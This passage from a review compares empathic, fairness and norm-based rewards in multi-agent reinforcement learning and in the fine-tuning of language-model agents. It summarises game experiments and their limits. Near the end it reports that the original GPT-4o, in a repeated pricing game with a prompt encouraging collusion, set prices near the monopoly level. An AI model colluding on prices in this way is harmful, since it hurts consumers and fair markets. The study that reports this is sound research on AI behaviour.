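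With the ledger, inequity-averse agents that estimated rewards shared the lever role in all eight runs. Their total fell to 13.1, but the poorest agent gained 1.3 per episode instead of losing 1. Empathic agents with the ledger shared the role in six of eight runs. The lost output came from poor coordination. Each agent pulled the lever at the first step with probability 0.35. If five agents decide independently at that rate, exactly three pull 18% of the time, which matches the observed share. Telling the agents how far ahead they had been did not raise the total much, because they still had no way to agree on who should pull next.

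In Clean Up, Mohamed and colleagues tried 24 versions of the ledger on empathic agents, and none clearly improved the poorest agent's position.

### Combining altruism and fairness

If empathic weights raise output and fairness terms spread it among agents, combining them in one reward might work better than using either alone. Wei and colleagues tested this with the function described earlier, which weights agents' future returns and gives low returns extra influence. They posted the paper online in July 2026, but it comes from the 2022 AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems, so its algorithms and baselines date from 2022.

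In Clean Up, each of their two agents put a weight of 0.3 on its own return and 0.7 on its partner's, with the fairness parameter ρ set to 0.2. By their formula, an extra point for the partner counts 2.3 times as much to the agent as one of its own when their returns are equal. The ratio falls to 0.8 when the partner's return is four times the agent's and rises to 7.1 when it is a quarter of the agent's. The agent is always benevolent, as it would be under an empathic weight, but it is more benevolent when its partner is poorer.

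The baselines were selfish agents, agents that received the average of both rewards, and inequity-averse agents. Wei and colleagues trained ten pairs with each reward and counted an agent as a cleaner if it cleaned at least 50 times per episode. The last three columns describe the harder version of the game, in which the cleaning beam failed half the time.

| Reward | Both clean, harder game | Both clean, normal game | Collective return per step | Equality of returns | Equality of cleaning |
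|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Shared average | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Own reward only | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0 |

Agents with a shared reward divided into one eater and one cleaner in every run, like the empathic agents of Mohamed and colleagues. The shared-reward agents cleaned almost as often in total as the agents with the combined reward, but got 0.64 points per cleaning action, compared with 1.03. An unreliable beam makes it hard for one agent to keep the river clean, so splitting the cleaning between both agents also raised output. This may not hold in larger groups, where specialised cleaners were highly productive.

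Wei and colleagues then varied one parameter at a time. As they shifted weight from an agent's own return to its partner's, the pair cleaned more, and at first shared the cleaning more evenly. When almost all the weight was on the partner, both returns and cleaning became much less equal. Increasing the fairness parameter did not change how much the pair cleaned, but it made both the cleaning and the returns more equal.

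Fairness mattered less in Harvest, the paper's version of Commons Harvest. All four rewards produced an equality of at least 0.88, so agents had little inequality to correct. Greater altruism stopped pairs of agents from stripping the map. In groups of five, changing the fairness parameter from 1 to −1 made no clear difference, and even −10 solved only part of the problem. Agents earned 0.72 per step with the combined reward, compared with 0.58 with the shared reward, 0.49 with the selfish reward and 0.43 with inequity aversion. These figures come from a single random seed for each reward.

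### Taking account of what each agent contributes

Inequity aversion is based on what agents earn, not on what they do for the group. The look-ahead is one response to this, and *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi, 2023) proposes another. Each agent trains a neural network to predict features of its next observation from all agents' actions. An agent's impact is how much the prediction changes when that agent is removed from the network's input, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Before comparing its trace with another agent's, each agent multiplies the other's trace by the other's impact.

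Suppose an agent has a trace of 3, and two others each have a trace of 1. One of the two has just cleaned the river and has an impact of 0.9, while the other has done little and has an impact of 0.1. Under ordinary inequity aversion, the first agent leads each of them by 2. The new method multiplies the others' traces by their impact, so the first agent leads the cleaner by 2.1 and the idle agent by 2.9, and is penalised more for being ahead of the agent that contributed less. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi intend this and describe it as taking more responsibility for less influential agents. But if the cleaner's trace is zero, it stays zero whatever the impact, so the method can't correct the most serious misjudgement of cleaners.

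The experiments compared the method with plain learners, ordinary inequity aversion, and social influence, which rewards agents for affecting what others do. The table shows the collective reward.

| Method | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 484 | 622 |
| Inequity aversion | 432 | 495 |
| Social influence | 554 | 476 |
| Inequity aversion with impacts | 663 | 686 |

Ordinary inequity aversion did worse than no added reward term in both games, although it had produced large gains in the 2018 experiments. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi used weights from those experiments and did not tune the settings for their own. In Clean Up, they ran each method 15 times with PPO and dropped its best and worst runs from the average. In Harvest, the methods performed almost identically with PPO. The Harvest differences in the table appeared when they switched to A3C, an older algorithm,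 with four agents and five runs per method.

The gain from using impacts may also have a simpler cause. Multiplying the others' traces by a number below 1 makes every lead look larger, so agents receive a heavier penalty for being ahead at the same β. A fair test would also run ordinary inequity aversion with a higher β.

### A universal rule against a shared reward

*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) comes closer to comparing a moral principle with concern for others. Its agents learn which action they would want everybody to take, much like the fully moral *homo kantiensis* of Alger and Weibull. Each agent values an action by estimating what it would earn if all agents took that action, and it updates this estimate only on steps where all agents happen to choose the same action. The moral principle is therefore in the learning rule, and the reward is still the agent's own game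 reward.

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared Kant-Q with team learners, which are ordinary Q-learners that receive the group's average reward. Using this reward is equivalent to an empathic weight of 1. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both kinds of agent always learned to cooperate, while selfish Q-learners always defected.

The results differed in a simulated fishery. Each month, every agent asks for a catch of 0 to 50 tons. A full lake holds 20 tons of fish per agent, and the stock left after fishing doubles, up to that limit. If every agent takes 10 tons a month, the lake refills each time and each agent catches 120 tons in a year. The table shows averages over five seeds. The exploration rate is the share of random moves during training.

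| Learner | Catch per agent, 5 agents | Equality, 5 agents | Catch per agent, 200 agents | Equality, 200 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kant-Q, shared exploration | 120 | 1.00 | 120 | 1.00 |
| Kant-Q, independent exploration | 50 | 0.95 | 20 | 0.61 |
| Team reward, exploration rate 0.5 | 2 | 0.84 | 48 | 0.59 |
| Team reward, exploration rate 0.1 | 113 | 0.70 | 20 | 0.74 |
| Selfish | 20 | 0.90 | 20 | 0.87 |

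Five team learners with the lower exploration rate nearly matched the best total, but they divided it unequally. They had learned how much the group should take, but the average reward did not depend on how they divided it.

Kant-Q's success depended on shared exploration, in which the agents use a common random seed so that they all try the same action at every step. When five agents explored independently, all five would choose a given action that none of them currently favoured only about once in a million visits to a state. Training lasted a million steps, so most estimates never changed.

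Shared exploration also undermines the comparison. If all agents act alike at every step, Kant-Q updates its estimates every time, with the same update as ordinary Q-learning on the agent's own reward. Selfish learners that explored this way would learn the same policy. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave shared exploration only to Kant-Q, so the fishery results are better evidence about exploration than about universal rules and shared rewards.

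### Limits of the comparisons

Tuning affects all these results. Wei and colleagues searched for good values of their own reward's two parameters but don't mention a similar search for inequity aversion. The protocol of Mohamed and colleagues is fairer, but it uses only three tuning seeds. An inequity-averse agent with both weights at zero is a plain learner and would have scored 211 in Commons Harvest, so the tuned agents' average of −1,935 is partly a failure of tuning. The protocol also compares each term at its own best setting, so the terms may not be equally strong. In Clean Up with three agents, for example, the best empathic weight was only 0.01, though it applied to traces, where each apple counts for many steps.

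A small weight of this kind is very different from a shared reward, which several studies use to represent concern for others. Wei and colleagues note that when other agents' rewards have little to do with an agent's own actions, they add noise and slow learning. A shared reward can therefore fail because it is hard to learn from, even if the aim behind it is sound.

Group size changes the gap between the two kinds of reward. The next table shows Clean Up results from Mohamed and colleagues for agents that knew the true rewards.

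| Agents | Empathic weight, collective return | Empathic weight, lowest return | Inequity aversion, collective return | Inequity aversion, lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,010 | 0 | 820 | 216 |
| 5 | 1,530 | 0 | 964 | 96 |
| 7 | 2,609 | 0 | 345 | 11 |

With three agents, inequity aversion reduced output by about a fifth but left the poorest agent far better off. With seven, inequity-averse agents gathered little more than plain learners, which gathered 313 apples. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that an inequity-averse agent in a larger group has more agents to fall behind, though they haven't tested this. This can't explain the decline in Clean Up, where α was 0 for both group sizes, so agents weren't penalized for being behind. Agents with estimated rewards and the look-ahead did better in a group of seven, gathering 1,006 apples in total, of which the poorest agent gathered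 100.

Empathic agents did not always do better in larger groups either. In Commons Harvest with nine agents, the empathic group averaged −2,268 and the inequity-averse group −12,818. A study with only two agents, such as Wei and colleagues', can't reveal problems that arise in larger groups.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In Commons Harvest, social value orientation had the highest collective return, but the poorest agent earned more among plain learners than under any of the three social terms. The plain learners' returns were equal mainly because they were all low. In Mehta and Shah's lottery experiment, selfish agents had the highest total return, while those with the strongest guilt penalty had the smallest gap between partners, 1.55 compared with 2.55. However, the safe option pays both partners the same amount, so any agent that avoids gambling will reduce inequality,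 whatever its motive.

Most of these experiments also use agents with identical abilities and rewards. Demir and colleagues gave five of the ten agents in Commons Harvest a wider beam. Inequity aversion still raised returns above those of selfish agents, but it widened the gap between the two types of agent. Their other baseline, a target angle of 45°, also works as a fairness term, so their study doesn't compare fairness with empathy.

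The largest gap in the evidence concerns moral rewards based on norms. Mohamed and colleagues, Wei and colleagues, and Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi all use fairness to represent morality. No published experiment appears to compare a reward for following a norm with an adjustable empathic weight in a sequential game. The matrix-game experiments of Tennant and colleagues come closest, because their utilitarian reward is equivalent to an empathic weight of 1. Their utilitarian and norm-following agents all cooperated with one another, so those pairings could not show which reward works better.

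The game Clean Up could show how moral and empathy-based rewards differ. A designer might give agents a moral reward for cleaning whenever waste passes a certain level. These agents would learn to clean sooner than empathic agents, which gain only when somebody eats an apple, but they might keep cleaning when more apples would help nobody. The result would depend on the size of the moral reward and of the empathic weight, which have no common unit, so comparing one setting of each would prove little. A better test would vary both over a wide range and compare the lowest individual return in groups with the same total return.

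## Exploitation and populations with mixed motives

*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* points out that most research on sequential social dilemmas gives every player the same added reward, or none. A generous agent in such a group meets only other generous agents, but when separate designers build the agents, it will also meet selfish ones.

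Suppose a share s of the agents in a population have empathic weights high enough that they cooperate with anyone in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The rest are selfish and always defect. If agents meet at random, an empathic agent earns 1 + 2s per round on average, a selfish agent earns 2 + 2s, and the population averages 2 + s. Each additional empathic agent raises the population's average but earns one point less than the selfish agents. An owner who cares only about their own agent's earnings would make it selfish whatever the other owners do, so owners face the same dilemma when they choose reward functions.

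This changes if cooperators can find one another. Let p be the probability that an empathic agent's partner is empathic, and q the probability that a selfish agent's partner is empathic. The empathic agent earns more when 1 + 2p is greater than 2 + 2q, so p must exceed q by more than one half. Letting agents choose their partners might create such a gap, but that depends on which partners they learn from their rewards to choose.

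### Sixteen agents that choose their partners

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, tested mixed populations with nine types of agent. One was selfish. Four had the utilitarian, deontological, equality and kindness rewards from the researchers' earlier experiments with fixed pairs, where the selfish agent exploited most of the moral ones. The other four had the reverse of these rewards. For example, the anti-utilitarian agent tries to minimise the total payoff, and the aggressive agent gets 5 points for every defection.

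Each population had 16 agents, eight of one type and one of each other type, which gives nine possible mixtures. In every episode, each agent saw the last move of each of the other 15, chose one of them as a partner and played a single round of a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Each agent used one neural network to choose partners and another to choose moves, and both learned from the same reward. Agents chose a partner at random 10% of the time and a move at random 5% of the time. Tennant and colleagues ran each mixture 20 times for 30,000 episodes.

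Cooperation was highest, at about 70%, where utilitarian or kind agents were the majority. The makeup of these populations accounts for most of that figure, because utilitarian, deontological and kind agents all learn to cooperate almost always and together make up ten of the 16 agents in either population, or 62%. The other six evidently changed their behaviour little. Kind agents defected more and more for a time before they settled, although their reward favours cooperation with any partner.

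Deontological agents cooperated nearly all the time from early on, but a population with a majority of them reached only about 60% cooperation. They had learned to choose defectors as partners, especially the anti-utilitarian and aggressive agents, which then exploited them. Their only reward is a penalty of 5 for defecting against someone who cooperated in the previous round, so they can break the norm by accident only with a partner that has just cooperated. An agent that moves at random 5% of the time defects by chance in 2.5% of rounds. It therefore loses an average of 0.125 points per round against cooperators and nothing against defectors, a small difference that is enough to make defectors the better choice.

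As in the fixed pairs, nothing in the reward makes these agents cooperate with defectors. Here the network probably applied what it had learned about cooperators to defectors as well. As a result, these agents earned the lowest game reward of any type but a high moral reward. Adding the game reward to the penalty should stop defectors from being attractive, because an agent earns 3 points from mutual cooperation with a cooperator but at most 1 from a defector.

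**Selfish agents** defected almost all the time in most populations. The exception was the population with a majority of equality agents, where the selfish agent cooperated in nearly 40% of its games. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to the equality agents, which cooperated about 40% of the time. Their cooperation alone wouldn't give a selfish agent a reason to cooperate, since defecting earns one more point whatever the partner does. One possible reason is that an equality agent does best by matching its partner's move, so it may respond to cooperation with cooperation. But matching also means defecting against a defector, and this population had about as much mutual defection as mutual cooperation. It also had less cooperation overall than any other population with a prosocial majority.

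Even with partner choice, antisocial and selfish agents usually earned more game reward than prosocial ones. In earlier work with purely selfish agents, partner choice had encouraged cooperation because every agent preferred cooperators as partners, which left defectors out. In the mixed populations, some agents preferred defectors, and selfish agents could seek out cooperators just as well as cooperators could, so q rose along with p in the calculation above.

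### Pairs with unequal empathy

Albarracin, Mikeda and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, varied the empathy of each agent in a pair separately. Their agents use active inference, a framework from neuroscience, instead of reinforcement learning. An active-inference agent chooses actions that should bring about outcomes it prefers and reduce its uncertainty, and it combines both aims in a quantity called expected free energy, G, which it tries to minimise. An empathic agent minimises

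$$G_{social} = (1-\lambda)\,G_{self} + \lambda\,G_{other}$$

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the part of G that concerns outcomes is simply the expected payoff with a minus sign. The formula is therefore the convex mix of two agents' rewards from earlier sections, with λ in place of v. (This λ has nothing to do with the fading of reward traces.)

The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 5(1 − λ), so cooperation is better when λ is above 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5λ and defecting 1, so the threshold is 0.2. These agents are more likely to choose the better move but don't always choose it, so they shift gradually from defection to cooperation as λ increases.

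Albarracin and colleagues ran each combination of empathy levels for 100 rounds with 20 random seeds. When both agents had the same λ, mutual cooperation was rare at low values, passed 50% of rounds at λ = 0.40 and 80% at λ = 0.50. Their approximate formula puts the steepest rise at 0.451. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, put it at about 0.24. The newer figure is slightly above the threshold for a partner that cooperates, and the older one is slightly above the threshold for a partner that defects, so the difference between versions may come from what the agents expected of each other.

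When the two agents' empathy levels differed widely, the less empathic agent exploited the other. An agent with λ = 0.6 earned 4.9 points less per round than a selfish partner, where the maximum gap was 5. Against a partner programmed always to defect, it earned nothing in 100 rounds, while its partner earned 5 points in each.

The agent forecast its partner's defections almost perfectly and cooperated anyway, so poor prediction does not explain the exploitation. By the formula, giving a defector 5 points is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3 to the agent, while defecting is worth 1. Because the 0.6 weight is fixed, the agent keeps cooperating however often its partner defects. When the partner played Tit-for-Tat, both earned about 2.98 points per round.

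Two agents that modelled each other in the same way but had λ = 0 failed in the opposite way, by staying in mutual defection. They could predict each other but had no reason to cooperate, because they did not value each other's outcomes. The experiments with homeostatic agents also showed that predicting a partner and valuing its outcomes are separate abilities.

Better prediction has a small effect on cooperation, but the direction of that effect is uncertain. In the February version, learning about the partner slightly reduced cooperation between weakly empathic agents and cooperative partners, for example from 45.0% to 43.2% at λ = 0.2. In the August revision, it slightly increased cooperation near the threshold. In both versions, λ had a far larger effect.

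The effect of planning several rounds ahead also depends on the partner. In the revised results, planning ahead slightly reduced cooperation between two empathic agents near the threshold, because a cooperative move did little to bring about cooperation later. Against Tit-for-Tat, it greatly increased both cooperation and the agent's earnings.

### Uniform and mixed populations

In games where agents must do different jobs, mixed motives might help. McKee and colleagues tested this by giving the agents in some populations different target angles between their own reward and the others' average. In the uniform populations described earlier, every agent had the same target, either 0°, 45° or 90°. In the mixed populations, the targets varied around a mean of 15° to 75°, with a standard deviation of 6° to 11°. There were 12 uniform and 80 mixed populations for each game.

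| Population | Collective return, HarvestPatch | Equality, HarvestPatch | Collective return, Clean Up | Equality, Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed around 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed around 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed around 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

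In HarvestPatch, the mixed population around 75° produced a quarter less than the uniform altruists but shared its output far more equally. In Clean Up, it had both the highest collective return and the highest equality. (Equality figures mean little for the populations that earned about nothing.)

McKee and colleagues explain the inequality among altruists by noting that they all wanted the others to have the rewards. If every agent refuses to eat, none meets its target, so a few agents end up always eating while the rest serve them. Agents with varied targets can divide the work more evenly. In both games, the median agent also earned significantly more in mixed populations than in uniform ones.

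However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety. There was no uniform population at 75°, so the mixed population around 75° may have succeeded because of its mean. Unlike a target of 90°, a target of 75° requires the agent to eat something itself. Comparing wider and narrower mixtures with the same mean is a better test of variety. In HarvestPatch, wider mixtures did slightly better when the mean was high (p = 0.03). In Clean Up, there was no significant effect (p = 0.30).

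McKee and colleagues also examined one successful mixed population in each game, both with a mean of 75°. Agents with higher targets did more of what the group needed:

- In HarvestPatch, they more often left the last apple in a patch uneaten and kept further away from other agents, which prevented crowding.
- In Clean Up, they removed more waste and more often went to the river while there were still apples to eat.

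They also tended to end up in episodes where the others earned more relative to them. This is a mild version of the exploitation seen in pairs. The most generous agents give up more reward, although everyone in these populations was fairly generous and the group did well. McKee and colleagues did not test what happens when a truly selfish agent joins such a population. The outcome may depend on the game, as the number of inequity-averse agents needed for cooperation did.

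### Gifts that depend on the partner

One way to limit exploitation is to be generous only to agents that deserve it. Kong, Huang and colleagues, in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, built an algorithm for this called LASE, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. A LASE agent gives each of the others a share of its reward at every step. What it gives away it loses, so the group's total stays the same. The share depends on how much the other agent has just helped it, which the agent works out as follows:

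1. From its own view of the map, a network constructs what agent j probably sees.
2. A second network uses this simulated view to predict how likely j is to take each action.
3. A third network, trained on the agent's own game reward, estimates the agent's future return, Q, after the actions that everyone actually took.
4. The same network estimates what Q would have been for each action j could have taken instead. The agent averages these values, using the predicted probabilities as weights.
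5. The difference between the actual value and this average, put on a common scale, is the share that j receives.

In symbols, the share that agent i gives to agent j in a group of N is

$$w_{ij} = \frac{Q_i(a) - \sum_{b}\hat\pi_j(b)\,Q_i(a_{-j},b)}{(N-1)\,(Q_i^{max} - Q_i^{min})}$$

Here a is the set of actions everyone took, b is an action that j might have taken, and a₋ⱼ is the actions of everyone except j. The hat marks a prediction. Qmax and Qmin are the best and worst values j could have brought about. If the result is negative, the agent gives nothing. It learns from the total of what it keeps and what others give it.

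In a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, the formula reduces to a share of 1 − c if the partner cooperates and zero if it defects, where c is the probability with which the agent expected the partner to cooperate. The less a LASE agent expects cooperation, the more of its reward it gives a partner that cooperates. A partner expected to cooperate only 20% of the time receives 80% of the agent's reward for cooperating, one expected to cooperate 95% of the time receives 5%, and one expected to cooperate every time receives nothing.

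The shrinking gift prevents full cooperation, because once each agent is sure the other will cooperate, the gifts stop and defecting again earns more than cooperating. Kong and colleagues used payoffs of 1.2 for defecting alone, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −0.2 for cooperating alone. Their update rule implies that two agents settle at a cooperation probability of 0.83. The trained agents reached about 0.93, while plain learners ended up defecting.

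### What the gifts achieved

Kong and colleagues also tested LASE in four games played over many steps, with five random seeds each. It nearly reached the highest possible total reward in sequential versions of the Stag Hunt and the Snowdrift game (another name for the Volunteer's Dilemma). In Coins and Clean Up, it did better than plain learners and inequity-averse agents but worse than agents trained on the group's total reward. In a larger Snowdrift game with eight agents, LASE scored a total of 233, slightly more than the 228 of inequity-averse agents. If the payoffs were the same as in the smaller game, the maximum was 528, so the method may work less well in larger groups.

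The four LASE agents in Clean Up scored 0.80 on equality, compared with 0.50 for agents trained on the total reward and 0.71 for inequity-averse agents. Plain learners scored 0.82, but they earned almost no reward.

LASE's equality score of 0.80 depends on what counts as an agent's income. In the run that Kong and colleagues describe in detail, one agent did all the cleaning and ate no apples, and the other three gave it gifts. Under their equality formula, a group of four in which one agent has nothing can't score above 0.75, so the 0.80 presumably includes the gifts. If agents can spend the gifts they receive, the cleaner is compensated for its work. If the reward is only a training signal, the gifts change what agents learn but not who gets the apples, and the cleaner is as badly off as the cleaners in empathic groups.

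Two further tests in Clean Up examined exploitation. In the first, a LASE agent played with one agent programmed to clean, one that only collected apples and one that acted at random. It gave the most to the cleaner and the least to the collector. In the second, it joined three plain learners. Its gifts led one of them to take up cleaning, so the LASE agent could eat apples. When an agent trained on the group's total reward replaced the LASE agent, the group earned about as much, but that agent did all the cleaning and earned nothing.

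LASE thus avoids the exploitation that an agent with a fixed empathic weight faces, but it relies on partners that learn from gifts. A partner designed to ignore transferred rewards has no incentive to change its behaviour. Kong and colleagues ask what would happen if agents could refuse gifts.

### Conditional empathy or reciprocity

Kong and colleagues call this mechanism empathy, drawing on evidence from psychology that people respond with less empathy to those who have treated others unfairly. LASE does include something like cognitive empathy, because it constructs the other agent's view and predicts its actions. But its rule for giving is a form of reciprocity, or an exchange of gifts for services, because it depends only on the giver's own expected return and not on how well the other agent is doing. An agent in serious need receives no gift if it can do nothing for the giver, while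 a rich agent receives one if it is useful.

In LASE, the agent that receives reward has an empathic weight, rather than the agent that gives it. If agent j gives agent i 20% of its reward, i learns from a sum that includes 0.2 times j's reward, so i gains when j does well. An agent that receives nothing does not gain from other agents' rewards. Agent j sets this weight in return for i's help, whereas the designer sets it in an ordinary empathic agent.

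Generosity can be conditional without becoming reciprocity. Albarracin and colleagues suggest letting λ, the weight an agent puts on its partner's payoff, rise or fall with the partner's apparent concern for others. The agent would still count its partner's outcomes as part of its own reward, but it would stop cooperating with a persistent exploiter. The researchers have not yet tested this.

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, such an agent and a patient selfish agent could both behave exactly like Tit-for-Tat. *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) found that reciprocity can also emerge during training when agents face random and uncertain social preferences. Returning favours is weak evidence of concern for others because several different rewards can produce it.

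Agents with different motives act differently when a partner can no longer return a favour. Suppose a partner that has always cooperated is about to leave the game, and an agent can give up 1 point so that the partner gains 2. An agent that has raised its empathic weight on this partner to 1 will do it, since it values the partner's gain at 2. A patient selfish agent won't, because it will never meet the partner again. A LASE agent won't make a gift either, because the partner's actions can no longer affect its return. This difference corresponds to Batson's distinction between helping as an ultimate goal and helping as a means.

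With conditional weights, an agent has to judge its partners from their behaviour, so it may mistake a partner that can't help for one that won't and withdraw concern from an agent that needs it. A single accidental defection also causes two cooperating Tit-for-Tat players to take turns defecting, because each copies the other's last move. In Albarracin and colleagues' simulations, pairs of highly empathic agents quickly returned to cooperation after such a mistake because their weights didn't depend on what the partner had just done. For the same reason, they had no defence against a partner that defected on purpose.

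## Moral rewards in the training of language-model agents

Most of the agents in earlier sections start as blank tables or untrained networks, but a language model starts with dispositions from human writing and earlier training, which a moral reward has to change. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, found that these dispositions vary widely between models. They had nine models play the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game framed as business decisions, such as whether to train a product on data that violates users' privacy. Without further training, the models chose the ethical option between 7.9% and 76.3% of the time. Ethical choices substantially lowered their payoffs: on a scale from the worst available payoff to the best, the most ethical model scored 24% and the least ethical 92%.

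### Fine-tuning on a matrix game

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, applied two of the moral rewards from their earlier experiments to Gemma2-2b-it, an open model from Google with about 2 billion parameters. It played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 4 for defecting alone, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. Each round has four steps:

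1. The model receives a prompt with the table of payoffs and both players' last moves. The moves have the labels "action1" (cooperate) and "action2" (defect), and the prompt never mentions the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that the model can't simply recite what it has read about the game.
2. The model answers with at most two tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. Each label is exactly two tokens long.
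3. A program finds the opponent's move and calculates the reward. Any answer other than the two labels earns −6.
4. After a batch of rounds, PPO makes the better-rewarded answers more probable. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model protects its general command of language.

The model played against either a program using Tit-for-Tat, in batches of five rounds, or a second copy of the model that was learning at the same time, in batches of three. Training lasted 1,000 batches, so a model facing Tit-for-Tat gave only about 5,000 answers. Training adjusted about 5% as many parameters as the original model has, so it fits on a single graphics processor.

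Tennant and colleagues compared four rewards: the model's own payoff, the sum of both players' payoffs (utilitarian), a penalty of 3 for defecting against an opponent that had just cooperated (deontological), and the model's own payoff minus that penalty.

The prompt in every case was a request for the move that would score the most points. A model trained with a moral reward could therefore learn to choose a different move from the one requested.

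### What the model learned

The model learned to defect against Tit-for-Tat when its reward was its own payoff. This is a poor reply to that opponent, because over five rounds that begin after mutual cooperation, constant defection earns 8 points and constant cooperation earns 15. Tennant and colleagues nevertheless describe it as an equilibrium strategy. The model probably learned to defect because training credited each answer only with the payoff from its own round, so it never learned that defecting would reduce its later payoffs.

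The utilitarian reward led to mutual cooperation. Learning to cooperate under this reward takes no foresight, because cooperating raises the sum of the payoffs by 2 whatever the opponent does. With the deontological reward, the model soon avoided defecting against cooperators nearly 100% of the time. It also came to prefer cooperation generally, although its reward was 0 for either move after the opponent had defected.

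The combined reward is a mixture that the researchers had not tested in their earlier work, and it should produce something close to Tit-for-Tat. The model did avoid defecting against cooperators, and it cooperated about half the time overall. Two players who copy each other's last move would also average about half, because the starting moves were random. They would always cooperate if both starting moves were cooperative, always defect if both were defections, and otherwise take turns cooperating.

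When two models learned together, the results were similar, with slightly more defection under the utilitarian and combined rewards.

Tennant and colleagues also tested whether a moral reward could undo selfish training. They trained models for 500 batches with each model's own payoff as the reward, then for another 500 with a moral reward. These models came to defect less, but they still cooperated less than models trained on a moral reward throughout. In later tests, however, the two groups played similarly.

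### Which behaviour carried over to other games

The researchers then had the trained models play the Prisoner's Dilemma and four other matrix games against an opponent that moved at random. The games used new labels, "action3" for cooperating and "action4" for defecting. Each model played ten episodes of five rounds, and the results are averages over five training runs. The researchers measured moral regret, the gap between the highest moral reward available and the moral reward the model earned.

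The deontological norm carried over well. In all five games, these models almost never defected against an opponent that had just cooperated, and mostly defected against one that had just defected. By contrast, agents with the same kind of reward had cooperated with defectors in the mixed populations. Since the reward is neutral after an opponent defects, the difference may come from the language model's original tendencies.

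The utilitarian models cooperated almost regardless of the opponent's last move or the payoffs. This worked well in Chicken but less well in three coordination games, and worst in one where the players have to defect to get the highest total payoff. The models had learned the behaviour that maximises the total in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not how to find the highest total in a new payoff table.

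*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games are too similar to prove that a moral framework has generalised. Two results support this objection. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the original labels, the models' behaviour changed, which suggests they had attached a fixed meaning to each label. The models also tended to repeat their trained pattern on unrelated prompts that used the same labels but had no payoffs, especially if the prompt mentioned a game or another agent's previous action. New labels are a better test, but the cooperative action still had the lower number, so a model that had only learned to choose the lower-numbered action would have looked just like the utilitarian one.

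### Transfer beyond matrix games

*Moral Intrinsic Rewards for Automated Alignment of LLM Agents*, a workshop version of the same work, names training across many diverse environments as the next step. *Pedagogical Games*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, examined which environments are worth using. It again trained models with explicit moral rewards in numerical games, without expressing moral content in words. The trained models took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in interactive environments whose subject matter was unrelated to the games.

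This transfer occurred only when the training games were repeated public goods games whose complexity matched the model's capability. Pairwise games of reciprocity did not produce it.

The first condition casts doubt on training with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because that is the standard two-player game of reciprocity. The models of Tennant and colleagues may have carried their behaviour over to other two-player games because a rule about the last move still applies there. Such a rule helps little in an environment with no partner to copy. In a public goods game, a player must weigh its own gain against a loss spread over a group, and many harmful actions outside games have that structure. This explanation is a conjecture, and others also fit the result.

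A plausible reason for matching a game's complexity to a model's capability is that a weak model may seldom find the behaviour that earns the moral reward in a complex game, while a strong model can earn it in a simple game with a shortcut, such as always giving the same answer. If this is right, a game that works for one model may stop working for its more capable successor, and designers would have to choose new games for each generation. The 35% figure is the largest reduction, so a typical one would be smaller.

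### Teaching a preference with worked answers

A designer can also teach a preference without any reward signal. In a study first posted in July 2025, Lu and colleagues calculated the best choices for two kinds of player in a trust game, an ultimatum game and a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first. One kind was selfish, and the other was *homo moralis*, which gives weight to what would happen if everyone acted as it does. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to reproduce these choices and the reasoning behind them.

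This is supervised learning, so the model imitates correct answers instead of discovering them by trial and error. It needs no opponent, and a small set of examples was enough to change GPT-4o's behaviour. But somebody must be able to solve the training games. A reward only requires a way to score what the model does, which is much easier than solving a game like Clean Up.

Lu and colleagues tested the models on two problems outside the training games. In dilemmas about self-driving cars, both the selfish and the moral versions endorsed saving the greater number of people. The selfish version's stated willingness to buy such a car fell when the dilemma put its own family at risk, while the moral version's answer did not depend on who was in the car.

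In the other test, two firms repeatedly set prices. The table compares the models' prices with the competitive level, where neither firm gains if it alone changes its price.

| Model | Prompt that encourages collusion | Prompt that encourages competition |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | Highest, near the monopoly price | Slightly above the competitive level |
| Selfish version | Moderately above the competitive level | At the competitive level |
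| *Homo moralis* version | Lowest of the three, but above the competitive level | Well below the competitive level |

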